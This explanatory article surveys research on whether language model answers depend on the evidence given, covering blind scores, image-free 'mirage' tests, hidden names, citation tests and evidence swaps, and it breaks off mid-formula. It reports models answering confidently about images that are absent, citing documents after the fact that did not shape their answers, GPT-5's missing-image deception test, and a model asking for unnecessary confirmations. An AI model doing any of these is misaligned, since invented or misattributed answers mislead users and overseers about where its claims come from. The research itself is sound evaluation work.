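# Training and testing whether model answers depend on the evidence they were given

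## What it means for an answer to depend on its evidence

Language models often answer questions about material in their input, such as a document, an image, a video or web search results. The evidence is the part of the input that should settle the answer, such as one passage among five or the few seconds of a video in which an event happens. Evidence dependence is how much the answer, or the model's confidence in it, changes because the content of the evidence changes. Researchers measure it by editing the evidence and running the model again, and some of them train models on the same edits.

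Much of the work on text concerns retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A RAG system searches a collection for passages that look relevant to a question, puts them into the model's prompt and has the model write an answer from them, often citing a passage for each sentence.

PayPal (2026) announced on 3 February that Enrique Lores, who had run HP for more than six years, would succeed Alex Chriss as its chief executive on 1 March. Suppose a RAG system retrieves this press release for the question "Which former head of HP now runs PayPal?" and the model answers "Enrique Lores". The answer is correct, and the press release is enough to establish it. The model may have read the name in the passage, or it may have recalled it, if its training data included news from that month. It may also have guessed, because the question mentions HP, few people have run HP, and Lores did so until recently.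 The output is the same in all three cases. Recall and guessing both count as prior knowledge, meaning anything that lets a model answer without the evidence.

Models can answer more questions from prior knowledge than one might expect. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the reported training cutoffs of the models they tested. Without web search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna still got 24 of 103 open questions right. A similar problem occurs in temporal grounding, where a model receives a video and a description of an event and must say when the event happens. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, found that answering "the first ten seconds" for every video reaches two thirds of the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model.

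A user may not mind how a model reached its answer if the fact is settled, but it matters when the fact changes. In a prompt dated 8 August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked a deployed assistant whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's CEO. The assistant ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and said yes, citing paypal.com, although Lores had taken over as CEO five months earlier. The cited page was an old article, so we can't tell from the reply whether the outdated name came from the model's memory or from an outdated search snippet. Across seven model configurations, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened.

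That gap is only a correlation, but the result of a more direct test is consistent with it. On 50 claims about sports, gemma-4-31b accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the right page among search results, and never when the page was in the prompt. The smaller qwen3-8b improved less, from 16 errors in 49 to 8. So putting the evidence in the prompt helps, but some models still give answers that contradict it.

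### Comparing two probabilities

Given a question q and evidence E, a model assigns the answer y a probability p(y | q, E). If we change the evidence to an edited version E′, the probability becomes p(y | q, E′). Evidence dependence is the difference between these two probabilities.

In a version of the PayPal question with invented numbers, two models both give "Enrique Lores" a probability of 0.90 when the prompt includes the press release. One model learned about the appointment in training, so it still gives the name 0.85 without the press release. The other took the name from the press release, so its probability falls to 0.15, which is roughly what it would assign from the hint about HP alone. Both models would score the same on accuracy with the original prompt.

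| Invented example | Model that remembers | Model that reads |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the passage | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability without it | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Fall in probability | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Fall in log-probability (nats) | 0.06 | 1.79 |

The last row uses log-probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product gets very small for long answers, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the answer's log-probability, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. For the reading model, it falls by ln(0.90/0.15) = ln 6, or about 1.79 nats.

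A drop in log probability can mislead because it depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. A fall from 0.06 to 0.01 is a drop of 1.79 nats, the same as a fall from 0.6 to 0.1, but in the first case the model gave the answer a low probability even with the evidence. One way to exclude such cases is to count only questions that the model answers correctly with the evidence intact, as Jin and colleagues do.

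In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) measure how much the context changes the model's whole distribution over answers, not just a single answer. Their persuasion score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions with and without the context, the sum over all answers a of p(a | q, E) × ln[p(a | q, E) / p(a | q)]. If "Lores" and "someone else" were the only possible answers, the reading model would score 1.40 nats and the remembering model 0.01. They also found that, in one of the open Pythia models, context had less effect on answers about entities that were common in the training data, as one would expect if memory competes with the passage.

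A divergence measures the size of a shift but doesn't show which answer became more likely. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures movement toward a chosen target answer. The simplest form of the score is the increase in the target's probability when the context is added, so it matches the third row of the table.

After the edit, a researcher can either score a fixed answer or have the model regenerate its answer. To score a fixed answer, the researcher feeds it to the model token by token and records the probability the model assigns to each next token. This is called teacher forcing, and doing it before and after the edit gives two scores for the same string. To regenerate, the researcher lets the model write a new answer from the edited input and checks whether it differs from the original.

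Jin and colleagues prefer the fixed answer because a regenerated one can change even when the model has not lost its evidence, since it may just have made a different guess. Regeneration can also miss a real effect. Nguyen and colleagues found contexts that substantially raised an answer's probability without making it the model's top choice. But the fixed-answer score does not quite measure what a user would see, because some video models write out their reasoning before they answer and the audit by Jin and colleagues skips that step. They also report regenerated answers.

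Both methods are what Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, calls behavioural measurements. They show how scores change when the evidence changes, but not which internal computation produced a particular answer. A drop in score does not always show dependence on the evidence, since a model may react to a disturbance in any part of its input. This is why the definition includes the words "because the content changes", and why tests use placebo edits, which make an equal change elsewhere in the input.

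### Correct, cited or convincing

A model may answer correctly without using the evidence it was given. Xia illustrates this with two systems that both score 0.60 with their documents, but score 0.10 and 0.50 without them. The documents add 0.50 to the first system's score and only 0.10 to the second's, a difference that can't be seen from the 0.60 scores alone.

An answer that depends on its evidence can still be wrong if the evidence is wrong. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) describes models that answer correctly on their own but switch to the wrong answer when given an outdated document. A model that relied heavily on its evidence would name Chriss if given a PayPal profile from 2025.

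A model can cite a document that had no effect on its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties of citations that earlier work had conflated. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" from memory, then looks for a document that agrees and cites it. The paper calls this post-rationalisation. The output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the document.

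To look for it, they took a short phrase from the model's own answer, pasted it into another passage and ran the model again. Command R+, a model built for RAG, cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a version of the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead.

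Their rates were much lower, at 14.0% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 2.9% on a set built from web pages. The two studies used different models, and Wallat and colleagues counted only reruns in which the phrase reappeared, so the figures are not directly comparable. More importantly, the test evaluates only the citation. If a citation marker moves to a few planted words, it was not a reliable record of the source, but the name "Heath Ledger" may still have come from the Ledger article. Finding out requires editing the article and checking whether the answer changes.

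(The vocabulary is not uniform. Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful when the cited page contradicts the reply, which Wallat and colleagues would call an incorrect citation.)

Explanations raise the same difficulty. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation for it. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would work better with this system because the highlights would reveal its errors, even though they would not reflect its reasoning.

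They advise keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because it measures plausibility, and treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. There is still no settled way to measure it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

Evidence dependence differs from faithfulness, though, because it is a property of the answer rather than the explanation. If the model in the example that answers from memory said "I already knew this", its explanation would be perfectly faithful, but its evidence dependence would still be close to zero. Research on both topics uses some of the same tools, mainly erasing text and measuring how the model's confidence changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned this method into scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

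### Enough and needed

Evidence is enough for an answer if a model can reach the answer with that evidence. It is needed if removing it prevents the model from reaching the answer or makes the model much less confident in the answer. In the example, the press release is enough for both models, but only the reading model needs it.

Sufficiency can be defined for the text alone or for the text together with a model. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes the first approach and calls a context sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. The answer need not be true, so the old profile that names Chriss is sufficient context for "Who runs PayPal?" *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) defines sufficiency for a particular model, as the probability that its answer will be correct given that evidence, so a half-complete passage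 can be enough for only those models that can supply the missing information. The difference matters in practice because the leading models tested in *Sufficient Context* answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the text alone was insufficient.

Whether a passage is needed depends on what else is in the prompt. *CoverSynth* (2026) measures necessity by removing one piece of evidence at a time and checking whether the reader model then gets the question wrong. If the prompt holds both a press release and a newspaper report of the same appointment, the model can lose either one and still answer from the other, so both get low scores, even though it cannot answer once both are removed. A low score for a single passage is therefore weak grounds for saying that a model ignores its evidence.

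Training can make evidence sufficient for an answer more often without making it more necessary. Jin and colleagues audited three public video models that other groups had trained for accuracy. When they moved an event's frames to another point in the video, these models' answers followed the event 15 to 21 points more often than the base model's did, so the frames were more often enough to determine where the answer placed the event. But the frames had not become more necessary. Compared with blacking out the same number of other frames, blacking out the event reduced the trained models' confidence no more than it reduced the base model's, within measurement noise.

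### Three edits and the ideal response to each

A researcher can remove only the evidence, remove everything except the question, or replace the evidence with something else. The model's correct response depends on the edit and on the instructions, because some systems let a model answer from memory and others forbid it.

| Edit | In the PayPal example | Ideal response if memory is allowed | Ideal response if only the passages count |
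|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Cut every mention of Lores, keep the rest of the press release | Answer from memory if it holds the fact, otherwise abstain | Say that the text does not settle it |
| Withhold entirely | Give the question alone | Answer from memory if it holds the fact, otherwise abstain | Abstain |
| Swap for an unrelated passage | Give a text about medieval poetry | Ignore the text and proceed as if it were absent | Abstain |
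| Swap for an altered passage | Replace "Lores" with an invented name | Give the invented name | Give the invented name |

The column that allows memory largely follows Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), who ranked relevant context above the model's stored knowledge and stored knowledge above irrelevant context in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*. They trained models to give the altered answer when the passage was altered, and to repeat their own closed-book answer when the passage was irrelevant or empty. The abstention rule comes from Joren and colleagues, who hold that a model should decline to answer when the context and its own knowledge together are not enough. The stricter column matches Khan and Bhuyan's prompt, which instructed the model to rely only on the numbered passages and otherwise say that it did not know.

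The bottom row is open to dispute, because a model that knows who runs PayPal might do better to object to the invented name than to repeat it. An altered passage tests whether a model can follow its evidence, but does not establish that it always should. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the right amount of sensitivity varies with the task: a summary of a news article should stick to the article, while a critique of its objectivity may need outside knowledge.

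A model can respond properly when researchers withhold all the evidence but fail when they remove only the decisive sentence. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) trained a fact-checking model to recognise insufficient evidence from examples in which a placeholder replaced the evidence. The model scored perfectly on new placeholders, but it recognised none of 54 human-checked examples of on-topic, incomplete text as insufficient.

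*Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (Shao, 2026) shuffles evidence between test items, keeps each question and its correct label, and measures the fall in accuracy. A fall near zero means that accuracy did not depend on which evidence the system received. A large fall is harder to interpret, because part of it may come from the new text distracting the model rather than from the loss of the original evidence. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which models dropped an answer they had given correctly from memory in over 60% of cases when a passage preceded the question, whether or not the passage was relevant.

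## Withholding the evidence: correct answers from prior knowledge

The simplest way to measure prior knowledge is to ask the question without giving the model any of the evidence. A model's accuracy without the evidence is its blind score.

Researchers first used blind scores to check datasets. In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, so the hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the answer. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier that was given only the hypotheses. On six of ten datasets, it did better than always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, a large dataset built from image captions, it was right 69.0% of the time, against 34.3% for the most common label. Crowd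 workers had written the SNLI hypotheses, one for each label, and certain words revealed the label.

Reading comprehension had the same problem. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) replaced passages with random text and trained existing systems on the altered data. On the Children's Book Test, where a system fills in a missing word after 20 sentences of a story, one model guessed missing verbs slightly better without the story (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). Performance on SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopedia paragraphs, depended much more on the passage. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 79.1 to 4.0, partly because the format required the model to pick its answer from the random words.

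For questions about images, *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reported 17.15% accuracy for a model given only the question and 19.43% for the best model also given the picture. People answering without the picture scored 7.86%, so the model had learned more than common sense, probably patterns in the dataset. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found such a pattern in another dataset, whose annotators had looked at the image while writing their questions. People rarely ask about things that aren't there, so answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy.

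Each of these partial-input baselines was a new model trained on incomplete inputs, so its score measured the cues a model could learn from the dataset. With today's models, researchers usually skip this training and run the finished model without the evidence. The score then also reflects facts the model learned elsewhere and test items it may have memorised.

### Questions about images that are not there

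In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on vision-language models, distinguishing how often a model answers as if it had seen an image from how often it answers correctly.

One test sent models 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, with no image attached. The mirage rate is the share of replies that neither mention the missing image nor express any uncertainty, as judged by GPT-5. For example, when asked to transcribe a handwritten note that did not exist, Gemini-3-Pro produced a reminder to check the date on the milk. The mirage rate averaged over 60% across the tested models, which included 2025 versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. Adding a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised it to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

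For the second, they defined a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

On six benchmarks, three medical and three general, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two versions of Gemini Pro (2.5 and 3) kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) without the images, compared with 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept, was therefore 71%.

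The mirage score formula doesn't correct for chance, so it overstates how well a model does without images. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions. A model that answered 75% of them correctly with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%. If every MicroVQA question has five options, guessing would get 20% right, and subtracting that 20% from GPT-5.1's accuracies with and without images would lower its score from 71% to 57%.

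Asadi and colleagues write that blind accuracy was larger than the accuracy the images added in every pairing of model and benchmark, but their own counts conflict with this in two cases. They give the number of blind correct answers for three of the models on three of the benchmarks, and these counts imply mirage scores between 47% and 75%. The two lowest scores are Gemini-3-Pro's, at 47% on MicroVQA and 49% on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, so there the images added slightly more accuracy than the model achieved without them. The general finding still holds, but 70–80% looks high for these three benchmarks.

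Their most quoted result came from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every frontier model they tested and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Alibaba had released the base model about nine months before the benchmark appeared, so the base model is unlikely to have already memorised the answers.

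This is a partial-input baseline like those from 2018 and should be interpreted the same way. A model trained on 100,000 examples can learn which options the question writers tended to make correct, and the radiologists presumably had no such practice. The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA scores don't measure the ability to read an X-ray, but much weaker evidence about how the frontier models answered, because they didn't have this training.

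### How the blind question is asked

A blind score depends on the prompt. In the runs above, the usual benchmark instructions told the models to answer from the image. When Asadi and colleagues instead told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tested this way. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with pictures, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

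They infer that the model has two modes of operation, and that it draws on hidden patterns in a benchmark only when it behaves as if an image were present. That is possible, but they tested only one model this way and did not examine its internals. A request to guess may instead make the model reason less carefully. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess in order to find and remove questions that don't need the image. Whichever explanation is right, this method would miss some of those questions. The designers of MMMU-Pro had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, and GPT-5.1 still answered 48% of the remaining questions correctly without seeing the images.

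Asadi and colleagues' remedy, B-Clean, is to test all the models being compared without images and delete every question that any of them gets right. With three models, this left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

Much of that deletion would happen even on a perfect benchmark. If three models guessed independently and at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. The filter also lowers the scores of the models used for the cleaning, because it keeps only the questions that all of them got wrong without the image. On the cleaned MicroVQA, the three models scored between 15% and 23% with the images present, about what random guessing would give. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using the cleaned scores only to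 compare the models used for the cleaning.

Models that decline to answer also complicate blind scores. A model that always points out the missing image has a blind score of zero, however many answers it could have guessed. AI companies want this behaviour, and some test for it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its slides included a deception result labelled "CharXiv missing image", as PC Gamer reported. CharXiv is a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. A correct guess that would raise a model's blind score therefore counted as deception in OpenAI's test. OpenAI's tests for deceptive behaviour go back to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model. OpenAI ran them again for the 2026 GPT-5.4 Thinking card and added two behaviours it had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking, one of which was asking for unnecessary confirmations.

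Missing-image test results and mirage scores can therefore move in the opposite direction from what a reader might expect. If a company trains its next model to admit when a picture is missing, the mirage score falls, even though the benchmark's questions are as easy to guess as before and the model may be no better at using pictures.

### Hiding the names instead

Sometimes a model can answer because the prompt contains a name. In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) examined life sciences benchmarks in which a model receives data about a gene, drug or disease and must predict a result already on record. If the prompt names the gene, the model may already know the result. Brilli and Georgila varied the names and the evidence separately.

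The main test used 286 gene-disease pairs. For each pair, a drug programme aimed at the gene had completed Phase II, the middle stage of clinical trials, and Anthropic's claude-opus-5 had to predict whether the programme went further. The prompt included a dossier of genetic evidence, such as allele frequencies and counts of known associations. Always predicting the more common outcome would have given an accuracy of 0.521.

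| Prompt | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Names and dossier | 0.783 | 0.725 |
| Dossier with the names hidden | 0.531 | 0.639 |
| Names without the dossier | 0.836 | 0.722 |
| False names | 0.202 | 0.711 |

The model lost nearly all of its advantage over the majority guess when the names were replaced with meaningless codes, even though every number in the dossier stayed the same. Removing the dossier and keeping the names did not reduce that advantage. The model's stated confidence was about as high under a false name as under the true one, so it could not have been used to detect the reliance on names.

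A name could help because the model knows the biology of the gene and reasons from it, or because it might remember how the trials turned out. To test for memory, Brilli and Georgila ran a recall probe that left out the dossier and asked the model what the record showed instead of asking for a prediction. The model was allowed to answer "unknown". It gave a substantive answer for 238 pairs and was right on 83.6% of them, compared with 84.9% when it predicted the outcomes of the same pairs. The two sets of answers agreed 93.7% of the time.

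Stronger evidence came from asking the model how many drug programmes the source database listed for each pair. Its answers tended to rise with the true counts, with a rank correlation of 0.654 over 218 answers. Knowledge of biology would not yield a database's count of commercial programmes, so the model very likely had some memory of the records. It is less clear whether the model relied on that memory when predicting outcomes. The planned test of this found no link, at the level of individual pairs, between recognising a pair and predicting its outcome correctly.

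Hiding a gene's name also prevents the model from applying what it knows about that gene. Brilli and Georgila replaced the gene names with descriptions of what each gene does, but the model could identify the exact gene from 114 of 120 descriptions, so this did not separate knowledge of biology from memory of the record. The fall from 0.783 to 0.531 shows that the score depended on the names, but not why.

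#### Why the deletion result is hard to read

Accuracy rose by about five points when Brilli and Georgila deleted the dossier (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 8.5). They argue that deletion alone doesn't show that the model ignores the evidence or that the evidence confuses it, because deletion also shortens the prompt, changes its layout and makes it impossible for the model to use the dossier.

The usual remedy is a placebo edit, such as swapping in another pair's dossier. If that lowers accuracy as much as the correct dossier does, the content seems not to matter. Here the correct dossier, a dossier from another pair and a dossier with scrambled numbers all gave lower accuracy than no dossier. But the correct dossier held very little information. A simple classifier trained on its genetic features scored 0.495 on the same pairs, lower than always guessing the most common answer. A model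 that weighed every number properly would have gained almost nothing from the dossier, so it would have looked the same in this test as a model that ignored it.

A positive control added an artificial line to the prompt that agreed with the right answer 95% of the time. Accuracy rose to 0.962. When the line was unrelated to the answer, accuracy was 0.479, because the model followed the line in almost every case. The test could therefore detect the use of one decisive statement, but the control doesn't show whether it could detect the use of many weak numbers.

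#### Names matter more when the passage is missing

Two published tasks show the extremes of how much hiding names can affect accuracy. In one, the prompt gives little more than a name and a list of candidate genes, and hiding the name cut accuracy from 0.742 to 0.082, just below the 0.093 expected by chance. In the other, the prompt contains the DNA or protein sequences the question is about, and hiding names made no detectable difference, though that task had only 21 questions.

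A better test used LitQA2, a set of questions about biology papers in which each question comes with its key passage. For 96 questions, Brilli and Georgila blacked out a growing share of the passage's words other than names. They ran each version both with the names visible and with the names hidden.

| Share of the passage's words removed | Accuracy with names | Accuracy with names hidden | Difference |
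|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| 33% | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.010 |
| 66% | 0.865 | 0.771 | 0.094 |
| 100% | 0.531 | 0.396 | 0.135 |

The names did not help the model when the passage was intact. They helped more as more of the passage was removed, which suggests that the model relied on prior knowledge of the named gene or study when the answer was no longer in the text. The bottom row shows that the model could answer about half of the questions without the passage. A reader who saw only that row might wrongly suspect that the model ignored the passage when it had one.

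### From a gap to a share of the available gain

Subtracting the blind score from the ordinary score gives the gain from the evidence, but the size of a gain is hard to judge without knowing how large it could have been. A gain of 0.30 is excellent if perfect evidence would add 0.35, and poor if it would add 0.80. Xia therefore runs each question under four conditions: with no evidence, with the full context including distracting passages, with the few passages a search system retrieved, and with only the passages that human annotators marked as the evidence. If S is the average score under a condition, the share of the available gain that the model recovers is

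share = (S_condition − S_none) ÷ (S_annotated − S_none)

The worked example uses Qwen2.5-14B's F1 scores on 200 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one passage. The shares are calculated with the formula.

| Condition | F1 | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.241 | 0% |
| Three retrieved chunks of text | 0.590 | 66% |
| Full context | 0.733 | 94% |
| Annotated evidence only | 0.767 | 100% |

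The model recovered nearly everything the evidence had to offer when it read the whole context, and lost about a third when it depended on the search system. Since it could evidently read the passages, the likely culprit is the search, which must have missed some of the facts. (Xia reports slightly lower shares, 64% and 91%, because he averages over groups of similar questions.)

On artificial documents with invented facts, the same model answered no questions correctly without evidence, and its difficulty was in reading long contexts. With the full context, it answered 99.9% of questions correctly at 4,000 tokens but 16.3% at 32,000 tokens. With retrieved chunks, its accuracy stayed at 100%.

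The formula works only if the annotated evidence improves the score, because otherwise the denominator is not positive. For this model, that condition failed in 9 of the 38 groups of HotpotQA questions. All nine groups consisted of questions comparing two things, and the model's F1 on them was 0.698 both with no evidence and with the annotated evidence. Xia leaves such groups out of the average and reports how many there were. The resulting share describes only the questions for which evidence made a difference, so the plain scores should be reported with it. A share can also exceed 100%, because annotators may leave out a useful neighbouring sentence.

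Comparing average accuracy with and without evidence can hide losses, which are questions the model answers correctly only without the evidence. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly without evidence and 70 with it. It may have kept all 50 and gained 20, or it may have lost 15 and gained 35. In the second case, the evidence distracts the model on some questions, but the difference of 20 doesn't show this. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which compares AI judges with simple predictors that see less of the input, reports losses separately for this reason.

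### Correct answers from incomplete evidence

A model can combine prior knowledge with evidence, but a blind score treats them as alternatives. Joren and colleagues found that models often answered correctly from insufficient context, and examined how. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label each context as sufficient or not, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Under their strict standard, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

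Joren and colleagues sorted the correct answers from insufficient context into eight types. Some are lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, and some are labelling errors. In others, the model knew the answer before it read anything, which they think is the main explanation. Another type is a question that needs two facts when the context supplies only one. For example, one question asks which role in the sitcom *Married... with Children* was played by the actress who starred in *Claudine's Return*. The context names the actress but not the role, which a model that knows the sitcom can supply.

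Such a question would count as a failure in a blind test and a success with the context, so the comparison would attribute the whole gain to the evidence even though half of the answer came from memory. These cases are common enough to matter. After Joren and colleagues excluded every question the model could answer without context, models still gave many correct answers when the context was insufficient.

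Their figures also show how much a blind score depends on how often a model abstains. Without any passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question in their comparison, and with passages it abstained on 18.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. These models are from 2024, but the problem is general. If a model abstains on every question, its blind score of zero doesn't show how much it knew. The passages also seem to have made the models answer when they should have abstained, because they often gave wrong answers when the context was insufficient.

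Making a system abstain whenever the context is insufficient would throw away all the correct answers just described. Joren and colleagues instead used a small statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the answering model's own estimate that it was right. The system abstains when the predicted risk of error is too high. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions it answered by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

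### Could ignore the evidence, or did ignore it

A low blind score can make a flawed dataset look sound. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this with a deliberately flawed version of SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the pair determined the label. If the premise contains A, for instance, then B in the hypothesis means entailment, D means neutral and F means contradiction. Each code word appears equally often with every label, so a model that reads only the premise or only the hypothesis learns nothing from it, but a model that reads both can label every item correctly from the code words alone.

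They found a milder version of this in the real dataset. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% on SNLI. When they added a single word from the premise, its last noun, the score rose to 74.6%, so the model could now answer 15% of the questions that had looked too hard to guess. In one example, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying. The right answer was "contradiction", apparently because children near a camera in these captions tend to be smiling. Guessing from that association isn't inference, and a test that hides the whole premise can't detect it.

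A high blind score shows only that a model can do well without the evidence, not that it ignores the evidence when given it. GPT-5.1 had a high blind score on the full MMMU-Pro benchmark, but it was plainly using the images too. When Asadi and colleagues cleaned the benchmark, they kept 428 questions that three models had all got wrong without the pictures, and GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% of these correctly with the pictures. They say that they do not claim models never use images.

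Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the inference directly. They compare the model to a person learning a task from examples that happen to allow cheating. The person has to cheat if the context is missing, but may learn the task properly from the full examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on SNLI, where it scored 91% with both the premise and the hypothesis and 70% with the hypothesis alone. Then they picked examples that simple models had got right from superficial cues, and rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label.

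One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise put a girl with an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. The new premise put her on an ox in the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and be wrong. Across the 300 edited SNLI examples, RoBERTa was right about 73% of the time, compared with 16% for a model that only counted words and short phrases. Results were similar on a second set of 300 examples from a related task.

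The paper's title is a little too strong, however. RoBERTa did much worse on edits that changed the label from neutral to entailment, getting 42% correct. Some of its other errors were also confident predictions of the old label after the premise no longer supported it. It had learned to use the premise in most cases, but in some it still relied on the cue in the hypothesis.

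## Swapping the evidence: whether the answer follows

Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises were a swap, because they replaced the evidence with other content instead of removing it. The false gene names in the drug trial test and the video frames that Jin and colleagues moved were also swaps. A swap keeps the input complete, so the model still has the usual kind of passage or picture to work with. A well-designed swap also has a specific new answer that a model should give if it reads the evidence. If a researcher deletes Lores's name from the PayPal press release, a model that was reading and a model that was guessing may both abstain. If the researcher replaces it with an invented name, a model can hardly produce that name without reading it in the text.

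### Giving each question another question's passage

The easiest swap to carry out is a shuffle, in which each question keeps its correct label but gets another question's passage. Shao measures the effect as

ΔEvi = accuracy with the true evidence − accuracy with shuffled evidence

The second term is an average over several shuffles. Shao used eight but recommends at least 20. The table gives ΔEvi for a simple classifier that only weighs words, and for BERT and similar small language models.

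| Dataset | Word-weighing classifier | BERT and similar models |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −0.01 | 0.26 to 0.37 |
| FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia) | 0.13 | 0.63 to 0.68 |
| HotpotQA with new labels | about 0 | 0.002 or less |

On SNLI, the simple classifier did no worse with the wrong premises, but the stronger models did much worse. Deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis requires relating the two, which a classifier that adds up word weights can't do. A ΔEvi near zero may therefore mean only that the system was too weak to use the evidence, and Shao advises repeating the test with stronger models whenever this happens.

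The large falls on FEVER also need careful interpretation, because a model that made up an answer to every claim could show the same fall. In every shuffle, the tested model abstained on at least 1,980 of the 2,000 claims. Abstaining is the right response to an irrelevant passage, but ΔEvi counts it as an error because the original labels stay in place.

For HotpotQA, Shao assigned new labels using a rule based on question type, answer type and the number of supporting facts. The rule gave 578 of the 600 test items the same label. A system that always chose that label would be right 96% of the time whether or not the evidence was shuffled, so the near-zero result is weak evidence about whether models read HotpotQA passages.

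Shao also built an artificial version of HotpotQA in which the evidence made no difference to the labels. Guessing from metadata, such as the question type, reached only 64% of the full system's accuracy, so a check for guessable labels would have been fairly reassuring. But shuffling the evidence gave a ΔEvi of exactly zero. The two checks can therefore give conflicting results, though Shao designed this case to produce that conflict and found no natural benchmark where it occurred.

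### Changing the answer inside the passage

A shuffled passage usually has nothing to do with the question, so it doesn't support a new answer. To create evidence that does, a researcher has to alter the original passage. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated this for questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number. Their program finds the answer in the passage and replaces every mention of it with another entity of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

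They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. If p_o is the share of cases in which it keeps the original answer and p_s the share in which it gives the substitute, then

memorisation ratio = p_o ÷ (p_o + p_s)

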